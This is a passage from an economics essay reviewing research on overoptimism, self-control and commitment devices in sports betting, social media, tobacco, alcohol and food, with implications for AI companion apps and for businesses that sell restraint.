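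To measure overoptimism, Brown and colleagues asked participants how much they expected to win or lose per $100 bet over the next 30 days, then compared the answers with their accounts. The average participant expected to break even but lost $7.50 per $100. Paying people for accurate predictions didn't change their answers. If anything, participants remembered their past results as worse than they were, so forgotten losses don't explain the optimism. They may have credited their wins to skill and blamed their losses on luck, and so not taken past losses as a sign of future ones.

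To measure self-control problems, Brown and colleagues offered participants a "Bet Less Bonus", which paid $6 for every $10 they cut from their average daily betting over a month. This is equivalent to charging them 2 cents more for each dollar they bet. Participants chose between the bonus and various fixed sums of cash, which revealed how much they valued the bonus.

- Someone content with their future betting would value the bonus at the cash they expected to earn minus the enjoyment they would give up. This came to $15.72 on average.
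- Participants actually valued it at $17.58, so they were willing to pay $1.86 to make their future selves bet less.
- They expected the bonus to reduce their betting by $274, and $1.86 divided by $274 is about 0.7 cents per dollar.

Overoptimism was therefore about ten times as large as the self-control problem. In the previous section's notation, these bettors misjudged the price p by 7.5 cents, while the gap between the planning self and the tempted self, (1−β)δh, was 0.7 cents.

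The bettors also predicted their own behaviour fairly well, slightly overestimating how much they would bet over the next month. Comparing their planned and actual use would therefore not have revealed a problem, even though they were betting far more than they would have if they had understood the real price. People can buy too much because they misjudge a product, not only because it tempts them. A companion user might plan to chat for two hours a night, stick to the plan, and still be wrong in thinking it will make them less lonely.

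The experiment probably understates both problems. Only 555 of the 2,062 people who agreed to take part linked all their accounts, and people in serious trouble may have been less willing to do so. The final sample averaged 2.9 on the problem gambling screen, compared with 6.8 among weekly sports bettors in a separate American survey. Brown and colleagues say their study is too small to examine severe problem gambling, and their model leaves out habit formation.

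They also estimate the tax that would best correct both mistakes. For the average participant, the two mistakes add up to about 8.5 cents per dollar bet. The best single tax rate is lower, at 4.97 cents, mainly because the people who bet most are less overoptimistic. American taxes averaged about 2 cents in 2023, and in the model, raising them to 4.97 cents would cut betting by around 30%. But a single rate also discourages people who understand the odds and enjoy betting, so it achieves only half the benefit of a tax tailored to each bettor.

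### What operators reward

A parlay is a bet that pays out only if several outcomes happen, such as three teams winning on the same day. American sportsbooks kept about 9% of the money bet in 2023, but Brown and colleagues cite estimates of 20% to 30% for parlays. Parlays brought in most of the sportsbooks' 2024 revenue in the three states that report parlay revenue separately, and sportsbooks promote them heavily. In the experiment, people who bet mostly on parlays overestimated their returns by 18 cents per dollar more than people who rarely bet on them. They lost much more than other bettors but expected about the same returns.

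This is close to what the theory of naive consumers would predict, since parlays have the highest margin and appeal most to people who misjudge them. It's unclear whether parlays cause the overoptimism or attract people who already have it. If parlays cause it, the best tax on them would be more than three times the tax on other bets.

Operators also turn away customers who win. *Beating the bookies with their own numbers* (2017) describes researchers who bet real money using a strategy that had worked in simulations. Within a few months, bookmakers began refusing their $50 bets or accepting only smaller amounts, and the researchers gave up. *Gambling Away Stability*, a 2024 study of household finances by Baker, Balthrop and colleagues, notes that betting sites often limit or cut off frequent winners. In many markets, a minority of careful shoppers keeps prices down for everyone else, but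 bookmakers can identify and exclude such customers.

By contrast, many operators reward losing customers who spend heavily. Their VIP schemes give the biggest spenders bonuses, gifts and sometimes a personal account manager. Because membership depends on spending, these schemes reward both wealthy enthusiasts and problem gamblers.

Auer and Griffiths cite a 2023 speech by Andrew Rhodes of Britain's Gambling Commission, who said that one large operator had cut the share of its income from "high-spending customers" from 19% to 5% in three years. Across the operators that the regulator monitors, gambling revenue fell by about 16% even though the number of active accounts and bets rose. Rhodes attributed the fall to operators withdrawing from what they saw as risky betting. These figures suggest that companies would need many more casual players to replace the revenue from heavy spenders.

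### Few people use the limits

Most betting sites offer commitment devices. A deposit limit caps how much a customer can add to an account over a given period, and self-exclusion locks the customer out altogether. Few people use them, even though both are usually free.

Use of deposit limits and other tools looks highest in surveys of regular bettors. Gambling Research Australia (2022) found that 41% of them had a deposit limit in one survey and 32% in another. More than half of those without a limit said they were unlikely to set one. Account data give lower figures for customers as a whole. Heirene et al. found that 83% of nearly 40,000 Australian online customers used none of the available tools. Brown et al. report that the operator DraftKings told the Massachusetts regulator that fewer than 5% of its users in the state set limits. In their own sample, 93% had heard of limits and 7% had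 used them.

Making people choose a limit helps a little. Brown and colleagues required half of their participants to set a weekly betting limit for each account, but let them set it too high to have any effect. The average participant chose limits that would reduce their betting by 3%. Their model implies that removing self-control problems would reduce it by 7.7%, and participants' own stated ideals implied an even larger cut. Participants who didn't want to bet less almost never restricted themselves.

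Many of the people who wanted to bet less still declined a limit, even though they foresaw their own behaviour. Survey answers suggest that some were unsure how much they would want to bet in future and preferred to stay flexible. Low demand for limits therefore doesn't show that people are content with their betting or naive about it. Overoptimism gives them another reason to decline, because someone who expects to break even sees little need for protection. Showing participants their past results didn't correct this, because they already knew they had lost.

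*Wins, Windfalls and Willpower* (2026) examined how these tools work using a year of betting records from nearly 25,000 customers of two Australian platforms. Edelstein (2026), in *Study: Win Or Lose, Sports Bettors Keep Coming Back For More*, reports that only about 13% used any tool. After losing, customers were more likely both to switch a tool on and to switch one off. Deposit limits barely changed how readily people came back after a win or a loss. Warning customers that they had passed their own spending or time limit made them bet less often, but those who kept betting moved to riskier bets, with odds about 42% longer on average. Self-exclusion and tools for managing time worked better. Because customers chose which tools to use, some of these differences may come from who picks each one.

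One reason deposit limits fail is that customers can often raise or remove them. Another is that a limit with one bookmaker does not stop someone from opening an account with a rival, which is the problem in Kőszegi's second market.

Australians who sign up to BetStop, a national register, exclude themselves from every licensed online and telephone betting company at once. According to ACMA's *BetStop* (2026), 65,430 people registered between August 2023 and June 2026, and 40,160 of them still had an active exclusion at the end of that period. The rest had completed their exclusion or cancelled it early. Germany uses a government database to limit each customer's deposits to €1,000 a month across all licensed operators, though operators can raise the limit for customers who pass further checks.

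Compulsory limits can also reduce gambling among people who would never choose a limit themselves. Auer and Griffiths cite a study of Finland's state operator, where restricted opening and compulsory limits reduced gambling in physical venues between 2019 and 2022. Online gambling did not rise to offset the fall.

### Savings and debt after legalization

In 2018, the Supreme Court struck down the federal law that had kept sports betting illegal in most states. States then legalized it at different times, so researchers can compare households in states that had online betting with similar households in states that did not.

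Baker and colleagues studied bank and card transactions from a large group of American consumers. After legalization, more people bet and they bet more often. They didn't cut back on other gambling or other spending, but they saved and invested less. The effects were concentrated in households already short of money, whose credit card debt and overdrafts increased.

Other studies also find financial harm. A paper by Brett Hollenbeck, Poet Larsen and Davide Proserpio found it across the whole population of states with legal online betting, according to Front Office Sports' *Online Sports Gambling Leads to Huge Jump in Bankruptcies, Researchers Find*. *Sensible sports betting* (2026), the American Institute for Boys and Men's review of the American research, concludes that the harm is greater among young men and financially vulnerable households.

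New gamblers caused an initial spike in risky gambling after sports betting was legalized, but people who had already gambled contributed more to the long-run rise, despite making up only 17% of the sample in *The Effects of Sports Betting Legalization on Irresponsible Gambling*. The paper used a synthetic control, which estimates what would have happened in a state without legalization by combining data from other states. A later version, *Online Market Launch and the Distribution of Gambling Risk* by McCarthy, Taylor and Wilbur (2026), covers only regulated online gambling, so it can't show how much of the increase came from people leaving illegal bookmakers.

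Figures on addiction are less clear. University of Michigan's Ford School (2026) reports that online searches for help with gambling rose 23% above the expected level after legalization, but advertising for helplines could also increase searches. New England Public Media (2024) reports that Connecticut's rate of gambling problems was no higher in 2023 than in its previous study, published in 2009. However, the 2023 survey took place only about 18 months after online betting began there, which may be too soon for serious problems to show up.

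These studies measure what happened to people's money, not whether they regretted gambling. A household might save less because it enjoys gambling. To show that people are making a mistake, researchers also need to find out what those people expected, as Brown and colleagues did.

### Is betting just entertainment?

The industry replies that losses are what people pay for the fun of betting, much as they would pay for a cinema ticket. Several of the experiment's results support this. When Brown and colleagues asked participants why they bet, 81% said it made watching sports more fun, and only 2% said they couldn't stop. A fifth said they bet too much, whereas over half of respondents in an earlier study said they used social media too much.

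Brown and colleagues also asked participants how much they would have to be paid to stop betting on their linked apps for 30 days. The average amount was larger than the cost of their overoptimism, which implies that a ban would leave these bettors worse off on average. This calculation doesn't cover the worst-affected gamblers, or harm to their families.

But cinema-goers know the price of a ticket, whereas the typical participant in the experiment expected the entertainment of betting to be free, and 39% said they bet because they win money on average. In the transaction data, households paid for betting by saving and investing less, not by cutting back on other entertainment, as we would expect if they saw betting as entertainment. Some bettors may see it as a way to make money.

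The argument that gamblers are paying for entertainment is strongest for lotteries. Brown and colleagues cite evidence that lottery players don't overestimate their returns on average. In Connecticut, lotteries also got a smaller share of their revenue from problem gamblers than sports betting or casinos did. In Britain before the pandemic, however, the at-risk group's share was slightly lower for online sports betting than for lotteries. The argument is much weaker for parlays, where customers pay two or three times the usual margin without expecting to.

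## How much social media use would people choose for themselves?

Gambling mostly costs people money, while social media and free companion apps mostly take up their time. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, ran a randomized experiment with about 2,000 American adults between March and July 2020 to find out how much social media use people would choose in advance.

### A bonus and a time limit

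The participants installed an Android app that recorded which app was on their screen. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which people find especially tempting. At the start, the average participant spent 153 minutes a day on them.

A random quarter of the participants received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Consistent with habit formation, they still used the apps less than other participants did after the payments stopped, by 19 minutes a day in the first three weeks and 12 minutes a day in the next three.

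Participants learned about the bonus three weeks before it began. Becker and Murphy's rational addict would have started cutting down immediately, to make the paid weeks easier. The participants cut their use by only about 5 minutes a day, roughly an eighth of what the model predicts for someone who plans around their habits. They understood the habit, since they correctly predicted that the bonus would keep reducing their use after it ended, but they mostly didn't act on that knowledge.

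Allcott and colleagues also gave a random 60% of participants a commitment device that let them set a daily time limit for each app, starting the next day. When the time ran out, the app closed. Some participants could extend the limit immediately, some had to wait between 2 and 20 minutes, and some couldn't extend it at all. Nobody paid them to use the tool, but 89% set a limit below their usual use at some point, and 78% still had one in the last three weeks of the study.

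The tool reduced use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. The limits participants set would have cut their earlier phone use by 53 minutes a day, but participants often extended the limits. About half of the time they saved went to other apps on the same phone.

Allcott and colleagues measured how much people valued the tool by having them choose between keeping it for three more weeks and taking various sums of money. On average, participants gave up $4.20 to keep it.

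This demand for limits is much stronger than that of sports bettors, most of whom ignore the free limits on betting sites. One likely reason is that the surveys asked participants how much they would ideally use each app and then helped them set limits to match. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later policy paper, notes that people rarely use the limits built into phones and platforms, partly because they are buried in settings menus. Many people seem to value limits when someone helps set them up, but don't go looking for them.

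Participants were only slightly naive about their future use. Those without the bonus or the limits underestimated their use over the next three weeks by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%, even though the surveys had just reminded them of their recent use. In Kőszegi's model, an error that small can be enough for a seller to profit from an extension button.

### From 22 minutes a day to 31% of use

Allcott and colleagues represent self-control problems with a temptation term, γ. When the time comes, people act as if each minute on the app were worth γ more than they thought beforehand. This is the same kind of gap as (1−β)δh in Kőszegi's model. They also include a stock of habit, s, which grows with use, x, and fades over time:

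s(next period) = ρ × (s + x)

Here ρ is between 0 and 1 and determines how much of the habit carries over from one three-week period to the next. A larger habit stock makes each extra minute more attractive. Temptation therefore increases use both directly and through the habit it creates.

The 22 minutes saved by the limit tool is the paper's estimate of the direct effect. With habit included, the model implies that people would use the apps 48 minutes a day less, or 31% less, if they had no self-control problems.

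The estimate depends on assumptions about how demand responds to price and how quickly habits fade. It also assumes that the limits removed self-control problems completely, a cautious assumption because many participants could override the limits. The volunteers weren't representative of American adults, but reweighting the sample to match the population increases the estimate. Self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants, but more than 100 minutes for 13%.

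### The value of the rest

If 31% of social media use is unwanted, people would still choose most of it. When Allcott and colleagues asked about phone use overall, 42% of participants said they used their phones the right amount, and most thought their phones made their lives better.

The measured harm was also small. The bonus improved participants' overall well-being by 0.09 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores vary). The limit tool's effect was 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. The gains came mainly from better concentration and less distraction, with no clear change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. However, participants had reduced their use for at most six weeks when they answered these questions.

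Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs the average person $4.62 over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across American social media users. They cite estimates that a single platform provides from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. By these estimates, people can overuse a platform and still be much better off with it than without it.

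The market might not correct the problem, because a loss of about $1.50 a week gives the average user little reason to look for a gentler platform, while a third of people's viewing time is worth a lot to a company that sells advertising.

The data are more than six years old, and participants were using their phones more than usual because of the pandemic. Their answers about 2019 suggest that the pandemic didn't make self-control problems much worse. The effect of the limits also stayed fairly stable as the pandemic went on. But short videos have since become far more common, and they may be harder to stop watching than the feeds of 2020.

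### Users who wish the app did not exist

Researchers usually estimate consumer surplus by asking people how much they would need to be paid to give up a platform while everyone else keeps using it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues argue that this is the wrong comparison because it ignores the harm of being left out. They asked more than 1,000 American college students about giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks under different conditions. The table shows current users' average answers, using figures from Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues' *Product market traps in social media* (2026).

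| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student quits and other students don't | Would need to receive $55 | Would need to receive $47 |
| The student quits and researchers ask other participants to quit too | Would need to receive $39 | Would need to receive $37 |
| All participants on campus quit, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average user therefore values having the app when others have it, but would pay for nobody to have it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Students who didn't use the apps would pay even more to have everyone quit, which suggests other people's use made them worse off. When the researchers asked users why they stayed on a platform they wanted switched off, the most common answer was fear of missing out. The students weren't just expressing a dislike of technology, since only 5% wanted to live in a world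 without map apps.

The size of the trap is less certain. The campus-wide shutdown would go ahead only if two-thirds of a university's students signed up, according to Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues' 2023 working paper, and participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of that at about 45%. They therefore had less at stake in their answers than in an ordinary purchase. TikTok users also gave conflicting answers. In the payment questions, 60% put a negative value on the platform's existence, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. College students may also feel more pressure to keep up with their friends than older adults do.

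The trap differs from present bias because it doesn't require a failure of self-control. A student with perfect self-control could plan to spend an hour on TikTok, spend exactly an hour, and still wish that nobody used it. A time limit wouldn't help, because even when planning ahead, the student wants to stay on TikTok as long as everyone else does. People in such a trap need a way to leave together. Allcott and colleagues give the example of Wait Until 8th, an American pledge by parents not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade. It takes effect only when at least ten families in the same grade have signed.

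Platforms may profit from encouraging users to compete for likes and followers. *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (Donaldson, 2026) describes a model by Robert Akerlof, Richard Holden and DJ Thornton in which this competition pressures reluctant people to join, making the network larger but its users worse off.

Companions are less likely to create this kind of trap. People without a companion don't miss messages or invitations when their friends have one, and a companion can be good company even if few other people use it, so new companies should find it easier to compete with a gentler product. But companions could still make non-users worse off. If people spend evenings with a companion that they would have spent with friends, those friends have less company and more reason to get companions themselves. Zhao and colleagues found that people who gave up AI assistants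 saw more people in person. This fits the idea that companions take time away from friends, but it doesn't show that anyone gets a companion because their friends are less available.

### Why a longer session can be worth less

Even a company that wanted only to make users happy could fail if it judged their happiness by their behaviour. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping the host would take it away.

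In their model, a user looks at one item after another, such as posts or videos. After each item, the user's reflective self wants to continue with probability q. While it is interested, it gets an average value of v from each item and gives up W, the value of doing something else. But an impulsive self reacts first. With probability p, it moves on to the next item whether or not the reflective self has had enough. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. The average number of items in a session, T, and the session's average net value to the reflective self, S, are:

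T = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

S = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

In each equation, the first part covers the items the user wanted to see and the second covers those they saw only on impulse. For example, suppose v is 2 and W is 1.

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More worthwhile | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.8 | 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
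| Very moreish | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

The second and fourth versions would score equally in an A/B test of session length, although one is worth 10 to the user and the other is worth nothing. If a company can change only how moreish its content is, the version that maximizes engagement leaves the user with no benefit. If the content becomes any more moreish, the user quits "cold turkey", so the company would see engagement rise steadily and then collapse.

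This assumes that the reflective self knows how the impulsive self will behave. A user who can't predict this might keep coming back after the value has turned negative. Moreish content can also be more enjoyable, in which case engagement and value may rise together up to a point.

The companion user who planned to spend half an hour and stayed for two hours could have a high q or a high p, and the session length wouldn't show which. Allcott and colleagues suggest telling them apart by asking whether people would choose a feature in advance. Courts now face a similar problem in cases about addictive design, such as K.G.M. v. Meta.

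### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared engagement with stated preferences on Twitter. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm selected for each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and, for each tweet, asked whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

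Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the platform. For most content, predicted engagement was a passable guide to what people said they wanted. It failed mainly for political tweets, which people engaged with but would rather not have seen.

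Milli and colleagues then ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted. This reduced anger and hostility, but mostly by removing tweets from the other political side and tweets attacking the user's own side. The share of political tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. Stated preferences can also be one-sided, and a quick answer about a tweet may not reflect careful thought. The experiment had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with millions might find more civil tweets from the other side.

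### Do platforms gain by holding back?

People use platforms substantially less when their feeds aren't ranked by engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects evidence from a workshop with staff from seven platforms. In experiments in 2020, mostly chronological feeds reduced time spent on Facebook by 20% and on Instagram by 10% over three months. Several platforms had run such tests for months or years, and the reductions persisted.

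Smaller changes sometimes increased use in the long run. When YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in a comparison group. For a random group of users, Facebook removed most of its penalties for clickbait and other low-quality posts. Those users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

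Sending fewer notifications has had similar results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a Facebook test that sent people only relevant notifications. Time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. Meta (2022) reported that Instagram sent substantially fewer daily reminders about new stories, without reducing engagement, by skipping active users who would have seen the stories anyway. *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* describes a further reduction by Meta in 2025 that raised the share of notifications people clicked on. *Should I send this notification?* (2022) reports another live test, in which the best-performing system sent fewer notifications and had more daily users.

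But Pinterest gained daily users by prompting people more. In a test lasting over a year, it added badges, the small markers that alert people to something new. Daily users rose 7% at first and were still 2.5% higher in the long run.

Early losses seem to rarely become later gains. Sigerson and colleagues report the views of 26 experts, mostly from 15 platforms, who largely agreed that short and long tests usually point in the same direction. In 200 Netflix tests, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. However, two months may be too short to detect effects like those at Facebook, and companies tend to stop tests that start badly, so they may miss some changes that would have produced gains later. Sigerson and colleagues think companies may face a similar problem when they test changes to chatbots.

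In nearly all of these successes, the company gained because people used the product as much as before or more. They show that annoying or low-quality features can backfire, but not that a company can profit when people use its product less. A companion app could benefit in the same way by sending fewer reminders. To profit from ending conversations after half an hour, it would need the limit to make people remain customers longer or pay more.

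Few people choose restraint when they have to change a setting. Between 2019 and 2021, Instagram tested hiding the number of likes on posts, then made it optional. According to an internal Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the feature on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. The benefits of hiding likes are unclear. Donaldson reports research that found it reduced loneliness and negative feelings, but an internal Instagram study found slightly less negative social comparison and no effect on general well-being.

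Social networks founded on restraint have struggled to compete with the largest platforms. Path, which launched in 2010 with a limit of 50 friends per user, closed in 2018. Ello, which promised not to carry advertising, closed in 2023. But people who liked the idea may have avoided these networks because their friends were elsewhere. A restrained companion app would be a better test of demand, because its users wouldn't need their friends to join.

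## What do tobacco, alcohol and food show, and where have buyers rewarded restraint?

Social media companies have had about twenty years to find out whether restraint is profitable. Cigarette, alcohol and food companies have had much longer, and many of their customers say they want to consume less.

### Smokers who want to stop

Most American smokers want to quit. *Adult Smoking Cessation*, by VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues, reports that 67.7% of the 28.8 million American adults who smoked in 2022 were interested in quitting. About half had tried in the past year, but only 8.8% had recently succeeded. The share who want to quit may be lower in other countries, or when surveys ask about plans rather than interest. *Factors and reasons for planning to quit smoking* found that 45.6% of Spanish smokers surveyed in 2021 intended to quit, and 13.0% intended to do so within six months.

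Young smokers quit less often than they expect to. *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?* (Gruber and Mullainathan, 2002) cites American data on high school seniors who smoked. Of these, 56% said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31% had quit by then. Among seniors who smoked more than a pack a day, 74% of those who expected to quit were still smoking five years later, as were 72% of those who expected to continue.

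If present bias keeps people smoking, a surcharge could help them, and Kőszegi estimates how large it should be. He values an American life at $6.4 million and an extra year at the end of life at about $99,000. Smokers die 6.1 years early on average, so he values the life lost at $30.45 a pack. The surcharge that corrects for present bias is (1−β) times that amount, or $3.05 a pack if β is 0.9 and $12.18 if β is 0.6. By comparison, American state taxes averaged about 32 cents a pack between 1973 and 1998. Kőszegi's figures leave out illness before death and harm to other people. They could also be too low for naive smokers, who expect to quit soon and so think today's pack does them little damage.

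Gruber and Mullainathan tested whether smokers benefit from cigarette taxes. A tax should hurt Becker and Murphy's rational addict, but it may help a smoker who wants to cut down and can't. Gruber and Mullainathan matched cigarette taxes to surveys of happiness in the United States from 1973 to 1998 and in Canada from 1985 to 1998. A state might raise its tax during a recession that affects everyone's happiness, so they used age, education, income and other traits to predict who was likely to smoke, and compared those people with unlikely smokers in the same place.

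Gruber and Mullainathan found that people likely to smoke became less unhappy when cigarette taxes rose. Each extra cent of tax lowered the share who were unhappy by 0.156 percentage points in the United States and 0.048 points in Canada. The result held after they controlled for unemployment, local trends and other taxes.

The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, which is hard to believe. The estimates imply that a 50-cent tax would raise a likely American smoker's happiness as much as moving from the bottom quarter of incomes to the top, and that reducing smoking by 60% would eliminate unhappiness among American smokers. Gruber and Mullainathan themselves call the effects surprisingly large.

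### A savings contract for quitting

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, worked with a bank in the Philippines to test a product that let smokers choose a financial penalty for smoking. Smokers who signed up put money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money if they passed and gave it to charity if they failed.

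Of the 781 smokers who were offered the contract, 83 (11%) signed it. Convenience mattered, since 12% signed when a bank employee collected deposits each week and only 4% when they had to go to a branch. Nearly three-quarters of the smokers offered the contract wanted to stop some day, but only 18% wanted to stop now. Those who signed committed about $11 on average, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes over the six months. Of those who signed, 66% failed the test.

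The offer still seems to have helped. In a surprise test after a year, 9% to 15% of the control group passed, and the pass rate among smokers who had been offered the contract was 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points higher. The ranges depend on what Giné and colleagues assume about people they couldn't test.

The contract itself can't explain all of this. In the largest wave of the study, about 9 of the 49 people who signed passed the surprise test. Those 9 were less than 2% of the 515 people offered the contract, but the gap between that group and the control group was 3 percentage points, so some of the gap must have come from people who turned the contract down. Giné and colleagues suggest that hearing about the contract may have made quitting seem more achievable, but chance could also have played a part.

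### Filters and "light" cigarettes

Smokers have been much more willing to buy safer cigarettes than to agree to a penalty for smoking. In the early 1950s, news spread that smoking causes lung cancer. Filtered cigarettes rose from under 1% of American sales in 1950 to about half by 1960. Manufacturers later added "light" cigarettes, advertised as low in tar, and by the end of the 1990s lower-tar brands had over 80% of the market.

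The tar ratings came from a machine that took puffs of a fixed size at fixed intervals. Many light cigarettes had tiny holes in the filter, which let in air and diluted the smoke reaching the machine. Smokers often covered the holes with their fingers or lips. They also took bigger or more frequent puffs to get their usual dose of nicotine. In 2001, the US National Cancer Institute concluded that fifty years of changes to cigarette design had brought no benefit to public health.

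In 2006, the federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that tobacco companies had deceived the public about light cigarettes. American law has banned the words "light", "low" and "mild" from cigarette packs since 2010, and companies switched to colours, with Marlboro Lights becoming Marlboro Gold.

Demand for a safer product transformed the cigarette market but didn't make cigarettes safer. Smokers could notice milder smoke and lower tar numbers in advertisements, but they couldn't observe their own risk of cancer thirty years later, so companies improved what smokers could notice. Light cigarettes may even have done harm by giving worried smokers an alternative to quitting. A companion company could do something similar with a "wellbeing mode" that reminds users to take breaks but doesn't reduce the time they spend with the companion each evening.

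The share of American adults who smoke fell from 42.4% in 1965 to 11.6% in 2022. Health warnings, advertising bans, higher taxes and smoking bans all contributed, so we can't credit consumer demand alone. The gain came from people quitting or never starting, while the cigarettes on sale remained deadly.

### Paying to stay sober

The strongest evidence that people will pay for restraint comes from rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India. Schilbach (2019), in *Alcohol and Self-Control*, recruited 229 men who typically drank several measures of spirits a day and asked them to visit an office every evening for three weeks. A random third could choose how they were paid for these visits. They could take a fixed sum, or they could take 120 rupees if a breath test showed they were sober and 60 if they were drunk or slightly drunk.

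About half chose the sobriety payments, which paid at most 120 rupees a day, over a fixed 120 rupees. About a third chose them over a fixed 150, giving up at least 30 rupees a day, or a tenth of their usual earnings.

Men offered the payments were 13 percentage points more likely to arrive sober and had about one drink fewer beforehand. They mostly drank later instead, so their total drinking fell by only 0.3 drinks a day, which could be due to chance. Yet they saved over 50% more money at the study office than the control group. Restraint at the right hours can therefore help even if total consumption barely changes. A lock that covers only bedtime might help users of AI companions in the same way.

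Few other groups have been this willing to pay for restraint. Schilbach lists earlier experiments in which demand fell sharply once restraint had a price. In one, 59% of American students accepted a free restriction on their future choices about work, but only 9% did when it cost 25 cents. In another, 79% of students accepted a free restriction on gaming and 10% would pay for one.

Schilbach suggests several reasons why the drivers differed. Most had been drinking for over a decade, so they knew their own habits, and alcohol took a large share of their income. They also tried the sobriety payments for three days before choosing. At the end of the study, men who had received the payments were more likely to want them than men who had not. Some may have chosen the payments to please the researchers, though they gave up a good deal of money to do so.

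### Groceries ordered a week ahead

People choose healthier food when they order it in advance. *Advance Ordering for Healthier Eating?* reports field studies at workplace and university cafeterias in which lunches ordered ahead had about 100 fewer calories (roughly 10%) than lunches ordered to eat right away.

Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, tested whether people would stick to their healthier choices. They ran a free delivery service for 389 shoppers in low-income areas of Chicago and Los Angeles, who didn't know they were in an experiment. Shoppers picked their food from a list of 20 items a week before delivery. On arrival, the driver unexpectedly offered to swap up to four items for others on the list. About 46% of shoppers made a swap, and they ended up with less fruit, fewer vegetables and more calories, mostly from fat.

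Before later deliveries, shoppers could commit at no cost to making no swaps, and 53% did. The people who most needed this commitment were less likely to choose it, with 44% of those who had swapped food the first time accepting it, compared with 60% of those who had kept to their order. Offering the commitment had no detectable effect on what people ended up with.

This is a problem for any company hoping to sell restraint, because its first customers may already have their use under control. The product would then sell without helping much. The Philippine smokers differed somewhat. Those who already avoided places that made them want to smoke were more likely to sign up, but most who signed up still failed.

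Making everyone order in advance would affect more people but harm some of them. Sadoff and colleagues estimate that it would leave 15% of shoppers worse off by the standards of their earlier choices and 30% by the standards of their choices at the door. They estimate that restricting only people whose swaps conflict with preferences they show at both times would affect about 20% of shoppers and leave between 0.2% and 7% worse off. A seller would need detailed records of each person's choices to do this.

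### Products that sell restraint

Some businesses make money by helping people consume less of something, or do more of what they think is good for them. The table gives rough sizes for six of these markets.

| Product | Who profits | Size beside what it restrains | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine gum and patches | Drug and consumer health companies | Under 1% of world cigarette sales | Medicine |
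| Vapes | Specialist vape makers and tobacco companies | A few per cent of world cigarette sales | The product, in a market already shaped by cigarette taxes and smoking bans |
| Alcohol-free beer | Mostly large brewers | About 2% of world beer volume | Law, including Prohibition and drink-driving limits |
| Gym memberships | Gym chains | Tens of billions of dollars a year in the US, with no single rival product | Consumer demand |
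| App blockers | Small software companies | Tiny beside social media advertising | Consumer demand |
| Weight-loss drugs | Mainly Novo Nordisk and Eli Lilly | Tens of billions of dollars a year, against trillions spent on food | Medicine |

**Nicotine replacement** began as a medicine, and Americans needed a prescription for the gum until 1996. VanFrank and colleagues found that 36.3% of Americans who had recently quit or tried to had used medication, most often patches, gum or lozenges. American law requires most private insurers to cover treatment for quitting. Only 20.4% of uninsured people used any treatment, compared with 38.3% overall, so sales partly reflect insurance coverage.

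**Vapes** also supply nicotine, but they feel more like smoking, and they outsell gum and patches several times over. *Characteristics and Correlates of Recent Successful Cessation Among Adult Cigarette Smokers* (Walton, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found higher rates of quitting among people who used only e-cigarettes. This may be because determined quitters are more likely to try vaping, but randomized trials have also found that nicotine vapes help more people stop smoking than patches or gum do. However, many users remain addicted to nicotine, and vapes have attracted teenagers who never smoked. Vape makers profit from replacing smoking with a less harmful habit, and they have no reason to help users quit vaping.

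Laws restricting alcohol contributed a lot to the development of **alcohol-free beer**. American brewers sold "near beer" during Prohibition, and an East German brewery launched a beer for drivers in 1972. Big brewers can sell it without losing many sales of regular beer, because people drink it at lunch or before driving, when they might otherwise have had a soft drink. It is one of the few cases where the company that sells the tempting product also profits from the restrained one.

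**Gyms** sell people a plan to exercise. Kőszegi estimates that a half-hour session is worth about $25 in longer life and that the ideal subsidy is $2.51 to $10.04 a session. Unlimited memberships also encourage exercise, but gyms don't publicize how rarely members come. Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, notes that many gyms could easily publish average attendance because members swipe a card to get in.

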